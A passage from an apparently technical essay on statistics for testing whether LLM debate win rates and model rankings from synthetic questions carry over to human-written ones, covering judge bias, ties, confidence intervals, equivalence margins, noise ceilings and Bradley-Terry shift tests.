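In two other tournaments the judge was also the winner, so skill can't be separated from favouritism. The winning judge was GPT-4 in Moniri and colleagues' main tournament and Llama 4 Scout in Cao and Zhao's second one, on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 also beat Llama-2-13b by 21 topics to 0 when Llama-3-70b was the judge, so its own judging doesn't fully explain its strength. Changing the judge changed the winner in only one of Llama-2-13b's eight pairings, where a 0–5 loss to Mixtral became an 8–4 win. A Llama judge may have favoured a Llama debater, but Llama-2-13b also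 lost to Llama-3-70b itself by a smaller margin after the change, which favouritism towards Llama models would not explain.

The stronger evidence of favouritism comes from evaluations without debate, such as the translation test in which models that wrote and scored the texts ranked themselves first. Debate may reduce this favouritism, but nobody has shown that it eliminates it. A constant preference for A would inflate A's win rate on both question sets, so it would largely cancel out when the evaluator compares them. The preference is more harmful if it is stronger on one set, for instance because a model from the judge's own family wrote the synthetic questions.

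The judges should be unrelated to every candidate and every question generator. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report each judge's results separately. If a judge from candidate A's model family gives A a 70% win rate on synthetic questions and 62% on user questions, while unrelated judges give it 60% on both, the eight-point drop comes from the judge.

### Winning and being right

A win rate that stays the same across both question sets may still measure different things on each. In Khan and colleagues' reading test, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those debaters could quote from the story. Later results on code and logic puzzles are less encouraging.

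Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for its answer without an opponent. They used coding tasks and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, whose answers they could check. Judges were less accurate with debate in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one, by 5.1 points. Debate also made it harder for judges to notice when both debaters were wrong.

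*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports mixed results from debates in which a critic agrees or disagrees with a proposed answer. In an earlier version, which covered only code and logic, debate improved the judge's labels for three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. With one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of the relevant cases it identified) was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Two other pairs showed similar drops. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which are also hard for the judge, so the critic's influence may not explain the whole drop.

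None of these experiments ranked models by their wins, but they suggest that the link between winning and being right depends on the task, and perhaps on whether the judge can check what the debaters claim. A transfer check should measure this link on both sets. On questions with known answers, the evaluator takes the debates in which exactly one candidate's opening answer was correct and counts how often that candidate won. If the correct candidate won 34 of 40 such debates on synthetic questions and 24 of 40 on human-written ones, the verdicts on the human-written questions depend less on correctness. Equal win rates across the two sets would then be a coincidence rather than evidence of transfer. This test needs questions with a right answer, so the result may not apply to advice or writing.

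### Counting ties

A record of 20 wins, 6 losses and 4 ties gives a win rate of 76.9% if ties are dropped and 73.3% if each tie counts as half a win, so both question sets need the same rule. Even with the same rule, the win rate can shift between sets if one produces more ties.

Say A wins 75% of the debates that have a winner, on both sets. One debate in ten ends in a tie on the human-written questions and four in ten on the synthetic ones:

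| Rule | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 75% | 75% |
| Tie counts as half a win | 72.5% | 65% |

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect different shares of draws on synthetic and real questions. In three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, none of them on debates, 30–40% of votes were draws. Among 3,000 questions rated by GPT-4.1, draws were 37% more likely than usual on those rated very easy and 35% more likely on those rated highly objective. Two models with similar skill ratings were hardly more likely to draw than two with very different ones. Ignoring draws when updating the skill ratings made their predictions of later votes slightly more accurate.

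Counting a tie as half a win is a better main rule for a transfer check than dropping ties, because it keeps every question in the comparison. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that ties often depend more on the question than on the candidates, which is a reason to drop them, but the remaining questions may be unusual in different ways on the two sets. If the shift disappears when ties are dropped, as it does in the table, the sets differ in how often the candidates tie, not in which candidate is better when there is a winner.

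The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing any results and publish the wins, losses and ties for each set. The report should also give separate lists of the debates where the judge declared a tie, those where a panel had no majority, and those where a judge's output was unusable. An unusable verdict is a technical failure, so the evaluator should run the judge again instead of recording a tie or a default win. If the failures persist on one set, for example because its debates are too long for the judge, that judge is unsuitable for the comparison.

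## Reading a small difference between two win rates

In the Auto-Arena check, GPT-4-Turbo probably won 24 of 30 debates on synthetic questions and 22 of 29 on human-written ones, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much two such win rates would differ by chance. The calculations below use these inferred counts and are not from Zhao and colleagues.

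### How far apart chance can push two win rates

The *standard error* of a win rate is the typical distance between the win rate in a finite sample and the win rate in an unlimited one. For *n* debates on *n* different questions, with no ties, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the win rate. That gives 7.3 points for 24 wins out of 30 and 7.9 points for 22 out of 29. For two independent samples, the squares of the standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(7.3² + 7.9²), or about 10.8 points. The observed difference of 4.1 points is less than half of that. If GPT-4-Turbo's true win rates on the two kinds of question were identical, two samples of these sizes would still differ by at least 4.1 points about 70% of the time.

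A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true differences that fit the data, using a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Newcombe's method suits small samples. It starts with a separate interval for each win rate (a Wilson interval), here 62.7% to 90.5% for the synthetic questions and 57.9% to 87.8% for the human-written ones. It then combines the distances from each win rate to the ends of its interval:

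lower end = 4.1 − √((80.0 − 62.7)² + (87.8 − 75.9)²) ≈ −17

upper end = 4.1 + √((90.5 − 80.0)² + (75.9 − 57.9)²) ≈ +25

GPT-4-Turbo's win rate could therefore be 17 points lower on synthetic questions than on human-written ones, or 25 points higher.

The *power* of a check is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 30 points here. A true difference of 10 points would be significant only about one time in seven.

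Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes publishing the ratio of the number of questions used to the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The paper applies this ratio to models that answer the same questions, but the same calculation works for two separate sets of questions. Detecting a true difference of 4.1 points would take about 1,570 questions per set, and the Auto-Arena check had about 2% of that number. Kotawala adds that a ratio below 1 means only that the test is too small to reliably detect a gap of that size, not that the two results are equal.

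The usual textbook interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is almost the same as Newcombe's in this example, but it can fail badly when a win rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a candidate won all 30 debates on one set and all 29 on the other, both standard errors would be zero and the textbook interval would run from 0 to 0, wrongly implying that the win rates were certain to be equal. Newcombe's interval would run from about −11 to +12 points.

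Ties also change the standard error. If a tie counts as half a win, each debate scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the spread of those scores. For 20 wins, 6 losses and 4 ties, this gives 7.4 percentage points, while the formula for wins and losses alone gives 8.1.

### Testing for sameness

Zhao and colleagues called their two win rates consistent, and the difference between them would not be significant in an ordinary test. But the confidence interval for that difference includes 10 and 20 points as well as zero. A smaller check would have been even less likely to detect a difference, so failing to detect one shouldn't count as evidence that win rates carry over. If it did, evaluators could get such evidence more easily by asking fewer questions.

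An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. It starts from the assumption that the two win rates differ by at least the equivalence margin, and the data have to rule that out. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of +*m* or more and the other against −*m* or less, where *m* is the margin. Both succeed when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −*m* and +*m*. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.)

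The 90% interval for the difference in win rates in the Auto-Arena check runs from about −14 to +22 points. The check therefore fails to show equivalence within 5 or 10 points, and would pass only with a margin of about 22. At win rates near 80%, it could not have shown equivalence within 5 points whatever the result. Even if GPT-4-Turbo had won exactly 24 of 30 debates on each set, the interval would have run from about −17 to +17 points.

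The number of questions needed in each set, if the true win rates are equal, is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

The 1.645 sets the error rate of each one-sided test, and the 1.28 gives 80% power. The results for win rates near 78%, roughly GPT-4-Turbo's average, and near 50% are:

| Margin | Questions per set, win rate near 78% | Questions per set, win rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
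| 3 points | 3,270 | 4,760 |
| 5 points | 1,180 | 1,710 |
| 10 points | 295 | 430 |
| 15 points | 130 | 190 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A small true difference also increases that number, because it moves the interval closer to the margin. With win rates near 78% and a 5-point margin, a true difference of 2 points requires about 2,360 questions per set, twice as many as no difference.

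*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) develops equivalence tests for compressed models and gives a formula that calls for fewer questions. The formula has 0.84 in place of 1.28, which would give about 850 questions per set for a 5-point margin. But when the true difference is zero, chance can push the interval past either end of the margin, and 0.84 allows for only one of them. With 850 questions the power is about 60%, so two equal true win rates would fail the test about 40% of the time.

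A check with 1,180 questions per set would cost a little over $500 at the price Zhao and colleagues estimated. Finding that many suitable human-written questions is probably harder than paying for the debates.

*NOLLI* (2026) uses this kind of test, without debate, to compare language models' performance on Korean and English puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed. On three tasks with matching puzzles in both languages, 900 pairs per model were enough to detect a statistically significant difference for four models, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, which is small enough to ignore under the 10-point margin.

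### Choosing the margin from the decision

The margin depends on how the result will be used, so the calculation can't determine it. If a team adopts whichever model wins more debates, a drop from 80% to 76% doesn't affect its choice, but a drop from 52% to 48% reverses it.

A win rate's distance from 50% is what matters. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which compares verdicts by different judges, treats the direction of a result (whether the win rate is above or below 50%) as a separate measure. It counts the direction as significant if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), distinguishing a win rate of 65% from 50% takes about 114 observations at 90% power, while distinguishing 54% from 50% takes more than 1,200, even at 80% power.

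A team with a threshold can often just check whether the win rate on real questions is on the same side of it as the synthetic win rate, which is easier than showing that the two rates are equivalent. In the Auto-Arena check, the interval for the human-written questions alone is entirely above 50%, running from 58% to 88%. Those 29 debates are enough to show that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Haiku on questions like these, although they can't show that its win rate is within 5 points of the synthetic one. If the team required a win rate of at least 60%, the debates would not quite be enough to show that GPT-4-Turbo meets it.

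Answering the easier question is enough for one decision about one pair of models. An equivalence test is worth running when evaluators want to rely on synthetic questions for pairs they won't check again. They then need a margin that suits the closest decisions they expect to make. If they often choose between models that win 53% and 47% of their debates against each other, passing a test with a 10-point margin wouldn't help them.

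Published margins are justified in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test at 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Basing the margin on gaps between models is better suited to a transfer check, because it starts from the differences that matter when choosing a model. A difference below a fraction of the standard deviation is small compared with the variation between items, but it isn't necessarily harmless.

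The evaluator should fix the margin before running the debates on real questions, and can use the synthetic results, which are often available earlier, to see how close the candidates are. Reporting the smallest margin at which the test passes also helps, because readers with a different decision to make can then apply their own margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this for an LLM judge's pass or fail verdicts on 635 rules. One system failed to match Claude Opus 4.6 within the planned 5 points but did so within 7.

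### More questions or more debates

If the same two candidates debate the same question again, the winner may change. An evaluator with only 30 questions can therefore run ten debates on each and collect 300 results, but these give a less precise estimate of the win rate than 300 debates on different questions would.

Imagine that each question gives candidate A its own probability of winning. Two kinds of variation affect the win rate. The sample may contain too many questions that suit A, and on any given question A may be lucky or unlucky. Let var_q be the variance of A's probability of winning from question to question, and var_e the average variance between repeated debates on the same question. For *n* questions with *k* debates each,

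variance of the win rate = var_q/n + var_e/(nk)

Extra debates per question shrink only the second term. Extra questions shrink both.

For example, if A wins 96% of debates on half of all possible questions and 60% on the other half, its overall win rate is 78%. Then var_q is 0.18² = 0.0324, and var_e is the average of 0.96 × 0.04 and 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.1392.

| Questions | Debates per question | Total debates | Standard error of the win rate |
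|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 7.6 points |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 3.9 points |
| 30 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.3 points |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 2.6 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.4 points |

With 30 questions, the standard error of a win rate is at least 3.3 points. The difference between win rates from two such sets has a standard error of at least 4.6 points, so its 90% interval extends nearly 8 points or more either way and cannot fit within a 5-point margin.

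An evaluator who treats 300 debates on 30 questions as 300 independent results understates the standard error, reporting 2.4 points when the true figure is 3.9. Averaging the results for each question and calculating the standard error from the 30 averages avoids this. If each question is debated twice with the sides swapped, the two debates likewise count as one result.

Repeating debates on the same question is still worthwhile when questions are scarce. The best number of debates per question is √((var_e/var_q) × (cost of a question / cost of a debate)). If collecting a question costs four times as much as running a debate, the best number in this example is about four.

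To estimate the two variances, the evaluator has to run at least some questions twice with the same roles. If there are no ties, var_e is half the share of questions on which the two debates have different winners. In the example, the winners would differ on 28% of questions. Subtracting var_e from p(1 − p) gives var_q. The Auto-Arena check apparently used one debate per question, so its results can't be used to separate the two variances.

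Nobody seems to have published this split for debates. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured it for models answering alone, in tests with a correct answer. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using about 1,000 answers per model to each question. The noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half as large as the noise from generating different answers, much as in the example above. Debates may be similar, because both candidates face the same question and any difficulty they share cancels out. But the proportions depend on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question noise was larger than answer noise at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes answers less varied, but smaller at 0.8.

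### Noise from the judge

Part of var_e comes from the judge, which may give a different verdict when run again on the same debate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that 44.7% of the variance in scores from repeated judge calls was within questions rather than between them. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, researchers ran GPT-4o mini ten times on each of 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range across models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. Both studies concern scores for single outputs, and a choice between two debaters may be more or less stable. If a large part of var_e comes from the judge, the evaluator can reduce var_e by running the judge more than once on each debate, which takes less compute than repeating the debate.

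A judge can also consistently favour one candidate, and adding questions does not average this bias out. Studies that account for it can therefore seem to disagree about whether to add questions or judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that using more distinct questions always reduced total variance on MT-Bench, but that differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance that remained in the benchmark average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark to the choice of judge, and estimates that using fewer items and more judges would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost.

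*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that whether one judge is enough depends on what the judge has to do. When nine judges scored single answers from 0 to 5, they disagreed so much about which systems were better that no number of questions could make one judge reliable on MT-Bench, so the paper recommends adding judges before adding questions. But when four judges chose between two answers, they disagreed very little compared with the differences between the systems, and one judge was enough to rank the systems reliably. A debate verdict is also a choice between two candidates, so the second result is probably the better guide, though it rests on only 11 systems and about 20 questions.

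Even with paired choices, small differences were hard to establish. The smallest significant difference between two systems' win rates was 19.1 points with 30 questions and one judge, and 10.1 points with 500 questions. The equivalent figure for the Auto-Arena check is 21 points, which is lower than the 30 points given earlier because a true difference of 21 points would reach significance only about half the time. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and 70% of them were below the threshold for a benchmark of the usual size.

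The threshold hardly falls after 500 questions because the judges still disagree about the systems. This should matter less in a transfer check, because a judge's constant lean toward one system largely cancels between the synthetic and real questions. But more questions won't remove a lean that is stronger on one set than on the other.

### Paired and unpaired comparisons

Most evaluations compare two models on the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so comparing results question by question removes much of the noise. A transfer check compares the same models on different questions, one set synthetic and one human-written. Pairing these questions arbitrarily would not reduce the noise, so the comparison is unpaired unless each synthetic question has a closely matched human-written one.

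The advice in the statistical papers only partly carries over to a transfer check on independent samples. Wang gives the smallest significant gap between two models at about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, as 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 8 points for a paired one. Averaging many answers per question lowers these to 8 points unpaired and 2–4 points paired. A transfer check on independent samples can't reach the 2–4 point figure, however many debates it runs per question, because that figure requires pairing.

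With twins, the number of pairs needed depends on how often the two questions in a pair produce different winners. Singh calls the equivalent measure for compressed models *churn*. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. With one debate per question, replacing 2p(1 − p) in the sample-size formula with the share of pairs with different winners gives the number of pairs needed. If that share is 20%, a 5-point margin needs about 685 pairs, compared with 1,180 questions per set for independent samples.

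The share may not be that low, because repeated debates on an identical question can also have different winners. In the example with var_e = 0.1392, two debates on the same question have different winners 28% of the time, so the comparison would need about 950 pairs even with perfect twins. With four debates on each question, it would need only about 240 pairs of perfect twins, or 460 questions per set with independent samples, so twins and repeated debates work best together. Real twins fall somewhere between perfect twins and unrelated questions.

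A common mistake with sample-size calculators can give half the number of questions a paired test needs. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60% on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. A paired test needs 1,028 questions. Three widely used calculators or textbook formulas give 736 per model for an unpaired test, and multiplying that by 1 − 0.30 to account for pairing gives 515. This is too low because it adjusts the variance of one model's score, when the test depends on the variance of the difference between the two scores.

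Questions in a set can also be related, for instance because they concern the same document, and the set then contains less information than its size suggests. Kotawala estimates this effect for neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, grouping the questions by subject. It seemed to take 432 questions to tell one pair apart, but the corrected figure was 13,621 because the gap between the models was concentrated in a few subjects. A generator that writes ten questions from each document could create a similar problem in a transfer check. If there are enough documents, the evaluator can calculate the standard error from the averages for each document.

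### Where the statistical advice differs

The recent papers agree that evaluators should publish intervals but recommend different ones. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against intervals that assume a normal distribution when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, these 95% intervals contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For two independent samples, they mention Newcombe's method as an improvement but recommend a Bayesian interval because it is easier to program.

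The Bayesian method starts by treating every true win rate as equally likely, then updates on the observed wins and losses. For the Auto-Arena counts, it gives nearly the same interval as Newcombe's, −17 to +25 points. Under these assumptions, there is about a 65% chance that GPT-4-Turbo's true win rate is higher on the synthetic questions, and only about a one-in-three chance that the two true rates are within 5 points of each other.

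Wang accepts the normal approximation above about 100 questions. The disagreement has little practical effect on a check large enough for a 5-point or 10-point margin, unless one candidate wins almost every debate. For a pilot with 30 questions, following Bowyer and colleagues' advice is safer and takes no extra effort.

For twins, the choice of method is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between paired results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, finds that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions and prefers the older Bonett–Price interval, which was faster and more reliable in the worst cases. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, with fewer than 100 questions. Kotawala recommends the bootstrap for scores that are not simply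 right or wrong, but tested it on samples of 500, so the two recommendations mostly apply to different sample sizes. Arawjo's simulations of intervals for differences covered only paired data, so they don't show whether Newcombe's interval or the Bayesian one is better for a transfer check on independent samples.

There is a larger disagreement about whether to analyse the judge's verdicts at all. The intervals above estimate the win rate the judge would give over an unlimited supply of questions, and judge error can bias that rate differently on each set. Arawjo argues that researchers should never run significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In one set of simulations with right-or-wrong verdicts, a biased judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human raters, yet about 37% of tests were significant when there was no real difference. Larger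 samples make such errors more likely, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

The remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the debates, estimate the judge's bias from those, and correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction of this kind for win rates. The price is precision. If people judge N_lab debates out of N, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's, Arawjo gives the effective number of human verdicts as

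N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

If each set has 300 debates and 50 human verdicts, and ρ² = 0.4, each set gives the same precision as 75 human verdicts. At a win rate of 78%, the standard error of the difference between the sets doubles from 3.4 to 6.8 points. An evaluator who corrects for judge error this way will rarely be able to show that the two win rates are within 5 points of each other without hundreds of human verdicts.

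Correcting the judge's verdicts is essential for a claim about which candidate people would prefer. Uncorrected verdicts are enough for the narrower claim that this judge's results carry over from synthetic to real questions, as long as the report doesn't present the judge's win rate as a measure of human preference.

### Figures to publish

Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original. For none of them was a numerical margin set in advance or the question-by-question results released. Anand found similar gaps in 227 papers that compared systems with an LLM judge. About 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, and 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

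A published transfer check should give the number of wins, losses, ties, debates and distinct questions for each set. It should also report the difference between the win rates with its 95% interval, the method used to calculate the interval, and whether the comparison is paired. If the report claims that the results transfer, it should also include the margin, the reason for choosing it, the 90% interval and the number of questions required for that margin.

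If some questions were debated more than once, the evaluator should report the share that had different winners, and for twins the share of pairs that did, so that other evaluators can plan their own checks. If people also judged some of the debates, the evaluator should report the number of human verdicts, how the debates were sampled, and how the human verdicts correlated with the judge's on each set. The most useful addition is a file with one row per debate, listing the question, the roles, the judge and the verdict, because readers can recalculate everything else from it, including the result under a different rule for ties.

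## Comparing whole rankings across two question sets

Comparing two models can't show whether a ranking transfers, because two unrelated question sets would agree on their order half the time. Five models have 120 possible orders, so two unrelated sets would rarely produce the same one by chance. The Auto-Arena check had only two models, and they were far apart.

Testing a ranking requires more candidates, including some of similar strength. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models with a range of abilities, because correlations from smaller groups depend heavily on which models are included. Every pair of candidates debates the same questions, and the evaluator then fits a Bradley-Terry score to each candidate on each set. Ten candidates form 45 pairs. With 100 questions in each of the two sets, and each debate repeated with sides swapped,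 that makes 18,000 debates, which would cost about $4,000 at the price Zhao and colleagues estimated.

### Spearman's correlation

Spearman's correlation compares the two ranks of each model. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two sets and *n* is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The formula for ρ squares the differences in rank, so one model that moves four places lowers ρ more than four models that move one place each. The formula is exact only when there are no ties. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which compares generated benchmarks with reference ones, gives tied models the average of the ranks they share and computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

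Zhao and colleagues used ρ to compare Auto-Arena's ranking of nine models with Chatbot Arena's. For nine models, n(n² − 1) is 720, so ρ is 1 minus the sum of squared differences divided by 120. If there were no ties, their published correlations give these sums:

| Version of Auto-Arena | ρ with Chatbot Arena | Sum of d² |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.9167 | 10 |
| No discussion between judges | 0.8833 | 14 |
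| No debate, opening answers only | 0.8667 | 16 |

A sum of 10 could mean that one model is two places too high, which pushes two others down one place each (4 + 1 + 1), and that two pairs of neighbours elsewhere have swapped (2 + 2).

A few close results could have produced the drop in ρ from 0.9167 to 0.8667, which Zhao and colleagues say proves the effectiveness of the debates. Swapping two neighbouring models changes ρ by 0.0167 if they are also neighbours in the Chatbot Arena ranking, and by more if they are further apart there. The drop is therefore equivalent to three swaps of the first kind, or to one swap of neighbours that are three places apart on Chatbot Arena.

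Nine models give only an imprecise estimate of ρ. A rough 95% interval can be found by converting ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converting the ends back. For nine models and ρ = 0.9167, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.98, and without debates it runs from 0.48 to 0.97. For the extended ranking of fifteen models, where Zhao and colleagues report 0.9214, it runs from 0.77 to 0.97. These intervals assume that the models are a random sample of the models one might rank, but Zhao and colleagues chose them to represent well-known model families.

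Correlations are lower and less certain when the models are closer in strength. Lushtaku and colleagues compared LLM judges' rankings of 20 strong models with human rankings, in a study that did not use debates. One judge's correlation was 0.69, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.92. They attribute the low values partly to the choice of models, which were closer in strength than those in earlier studies. An evaluator can raise the correlation by adding a few very weak models, so a report should show the spread of strengths next to the correlation.

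### Correlations that nine models can't produce

Zhao and colleagues also report how well six existing benchmarks agree with Chatbot Arena on "9 LLMs", but none of those six figures is possible for nine models without ties. The sum of squared rank differences is always even, so with nine models Spearman's ρ can only take values 0.0167 apart. The 82.14% for length-corrected AlpacaEval fits seven models, the 85.71% for Arena-Hard fits seven or eight, and the 82.86% for MT-Bench fits six. The figures for MMLU and two other benchmarks don't fit any ranking of nine or fewer models without ties.

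The most likely explanation is that some models had no published score on some benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues left them out. This is an inference, because the appendix doesn't give the number of models behind each correlation, and ties could explain some of the figures. The appendix also gives the number of models in the primary experiment as seven in one place and nine in another. If the benchmarks cover fewer models than Auto-Arena does, Auto-Arena's 5.96-point lead over Arena-Hard is a difference between correlations calculated on different sets of models.

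The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. When Zhao and colleagues extended the comparison to fifteen models, Arena-Hard's correlation fell from 85.71% to 45.36%, while MT-Bench's rose from 82.86% to 88.73%. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in European languages, also drops models without published scores from its comparison with other benchmarks. That leaves five models, and the paper calls the resulting correlations descriptive rather than significant.

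### The noise ceiling

Suppose the rankings on synthetic and human-written questions have a correlation of 0.80. Some of the disagreement may be sampling error. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation we would expect if the source of the questions made no difference.

To estimate it, the evaluator splits the synthetic questions into two random halves, scores the candidates on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Repeating this with many random splits gives an average correlation *r*. The evaluator then does the same for the human-written questions. Each half has only half the questions, so *r* understates how repeatable the full set is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

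reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.82 on the synthetic set and 0.74 on the human-written set, the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.85. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the relation between these values and the correlation across two noisy measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, a true correlation of 1 should produce an observed correlation of about √(0.90 × 0.85) = 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.80 between the sets is therefore close to the maximum. Dividing 0.80 by 0.87 suggests that the correlation would be about 0.91 with unlimited questions. If both reliabilities were 0.98, the maximum would be 0.98, and a correlation of 0.80 would suggest a real difference between the question sets.

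*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared language models' predictions with human survey answers. Two random halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly on which questions had the highest average answers (a correlation of 0.98), so noise could not explain why a language model's predictions reached only 0.71. For gaps between ideological groups, the two halves correlated at only 0.35. One model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, more than the other half did, because the predictions contain no sampling noise of their own. Similarly, a very large set of synthetic questions can agree with a small set of user questions better than a second small set of user questions would.

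According to the survey study, both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, so applying them to the Bradley-Terry scores is safer. *Measured or Real?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formulas: the noise averages to zero for every item measured, the errors in the two measurements are independent, and no repetition shifts all the items at once. The correction can also fail when a reliability is close to zero. In one of the paper's examples, from image classification, it produced impossible correlations above 1 in 70 of 100 cases.

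If a judge always prefers one candidate's style, that preference affects every half of both sets and tends to raise all the correlations, so this calculation doesn't count it as noise. A result near the ceiling shows that the judge ranks the candidates similarly on both sets, but those rankings may be wrong.

An observed correlation that reaches a low ceiling is also weak evidence of transfer. If each set has a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling is 0.50, and an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with almost any degree of transfer. Reliability can be low because a set has few questions or because it hardly separates the candidates. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges whose scores were within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench, where tiny differences decided their ranks, but spread over 60.4 points on JudgeBench.

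An evaluator can shuffle labels instead of using the formulas. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the performance of the code they write, tests whether the programming language affects the ranking. It shuffles the languages within each problem and compares the average Kendall's tau between languages before and after. To check transfer on independent samples, the evaluator would shuffle the labels "synthetic" and "human-written" among the questions a few thousand times, keeping the size of each set fixed, and recompute the correlation each time. If the real correlation is lower than 95% of the shuffled ones, the source of the questions probably affects the ranking. With twins, the evaluator should swap labels only within each pair.

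### Testing whether candidates shift

A correlation summarizes the whole ranking in one number. To find out which candidates do better or worse on the real questions, the evaluator can fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the debates, with a separate *shift* for each candidate on the real set. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B on synthetic questions, and s_A and s_B are their shifts,

log-odds that A wins on synthetic questions = a − b

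log-odds that A wins on real questions = (a + s_A) − (b + s_B)

If every model's score shifts by the same amount between the two question sets, the shifts cancel and each pair has the same win rate on both. The test is therefore whether the shifts are equal, and only the differences between them are meaningful. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French arena ComparIA, handles the same ambiguity by centring the models' scores to sum to zero.

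Take three candidates with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and let only B shift, by 0.5:

| Result | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 57% | 45% |
| B beats C | 57% | 69% |
| A beats C | 65% | 65% |

One shift explains both changes in win rate, including the reversal between A and B. An evaluator who compared only A and B could not tell whether A had got worse or B had got better relative to the others.

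For a formal test, the evaluator fits the model twice, once with all shifts equal and once with the shifts free, and measures the gain in log-likelihood. With ten candidates, each question appears twice in each of the 45 pairings, once for each assignment of sides, so one unusual question can affect 90 debates. To account for this, the evaluator should shuffle the source labels among whole questions, refit both versions each time, and count how often the gain is at least as large as the real one. If the debates were independent, the evaluator could instead compare twice the gain with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of candidates. For ten candidates, a value above 16.9 would then be significant at the 5% level.

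Evaluations without debate have used similar statistical models. In *BONuS* (2021), each language model has an overall strength plus an effect for each language. A small penalty on large effects keeps the estimates finite even if a model wins every comparison, but it also makes real shifts look smaller. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) predicts a separate set of strengths for every prompt. The shift test is the simplest case, in which strengths depend only on the question set.

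Candidates can shift by different amounts without changing order. If the judge makes more mistakes on the real questions, the candidates' scores move closer together, so strong candidates appear to shift down and weak ones up. This can be tested with an intermediate model that multiplies the synthetic strengths by one common factor on the real set. If it fits about as well as a model with a separate shift for each candidate, the questions or the judge have changed the distances between candidates but probably not their order. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* found this kind of distortion when it compared eight LLM judges with human votes on 55 models. The judges' rankings correlated with the human one at 0.87 to 0.98, but their Elo scores were off by 28 to 63 points on average.

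As with win rates, finding no significant difference between the shifts doesn't show that they are equal. To claim transfer, the evaluator needs to set a margin, such as 35 Elo points (about 5 percentage points in win rate for well-matched candidates), and show that the 90% interval for every difference between two shifts lies inside it.

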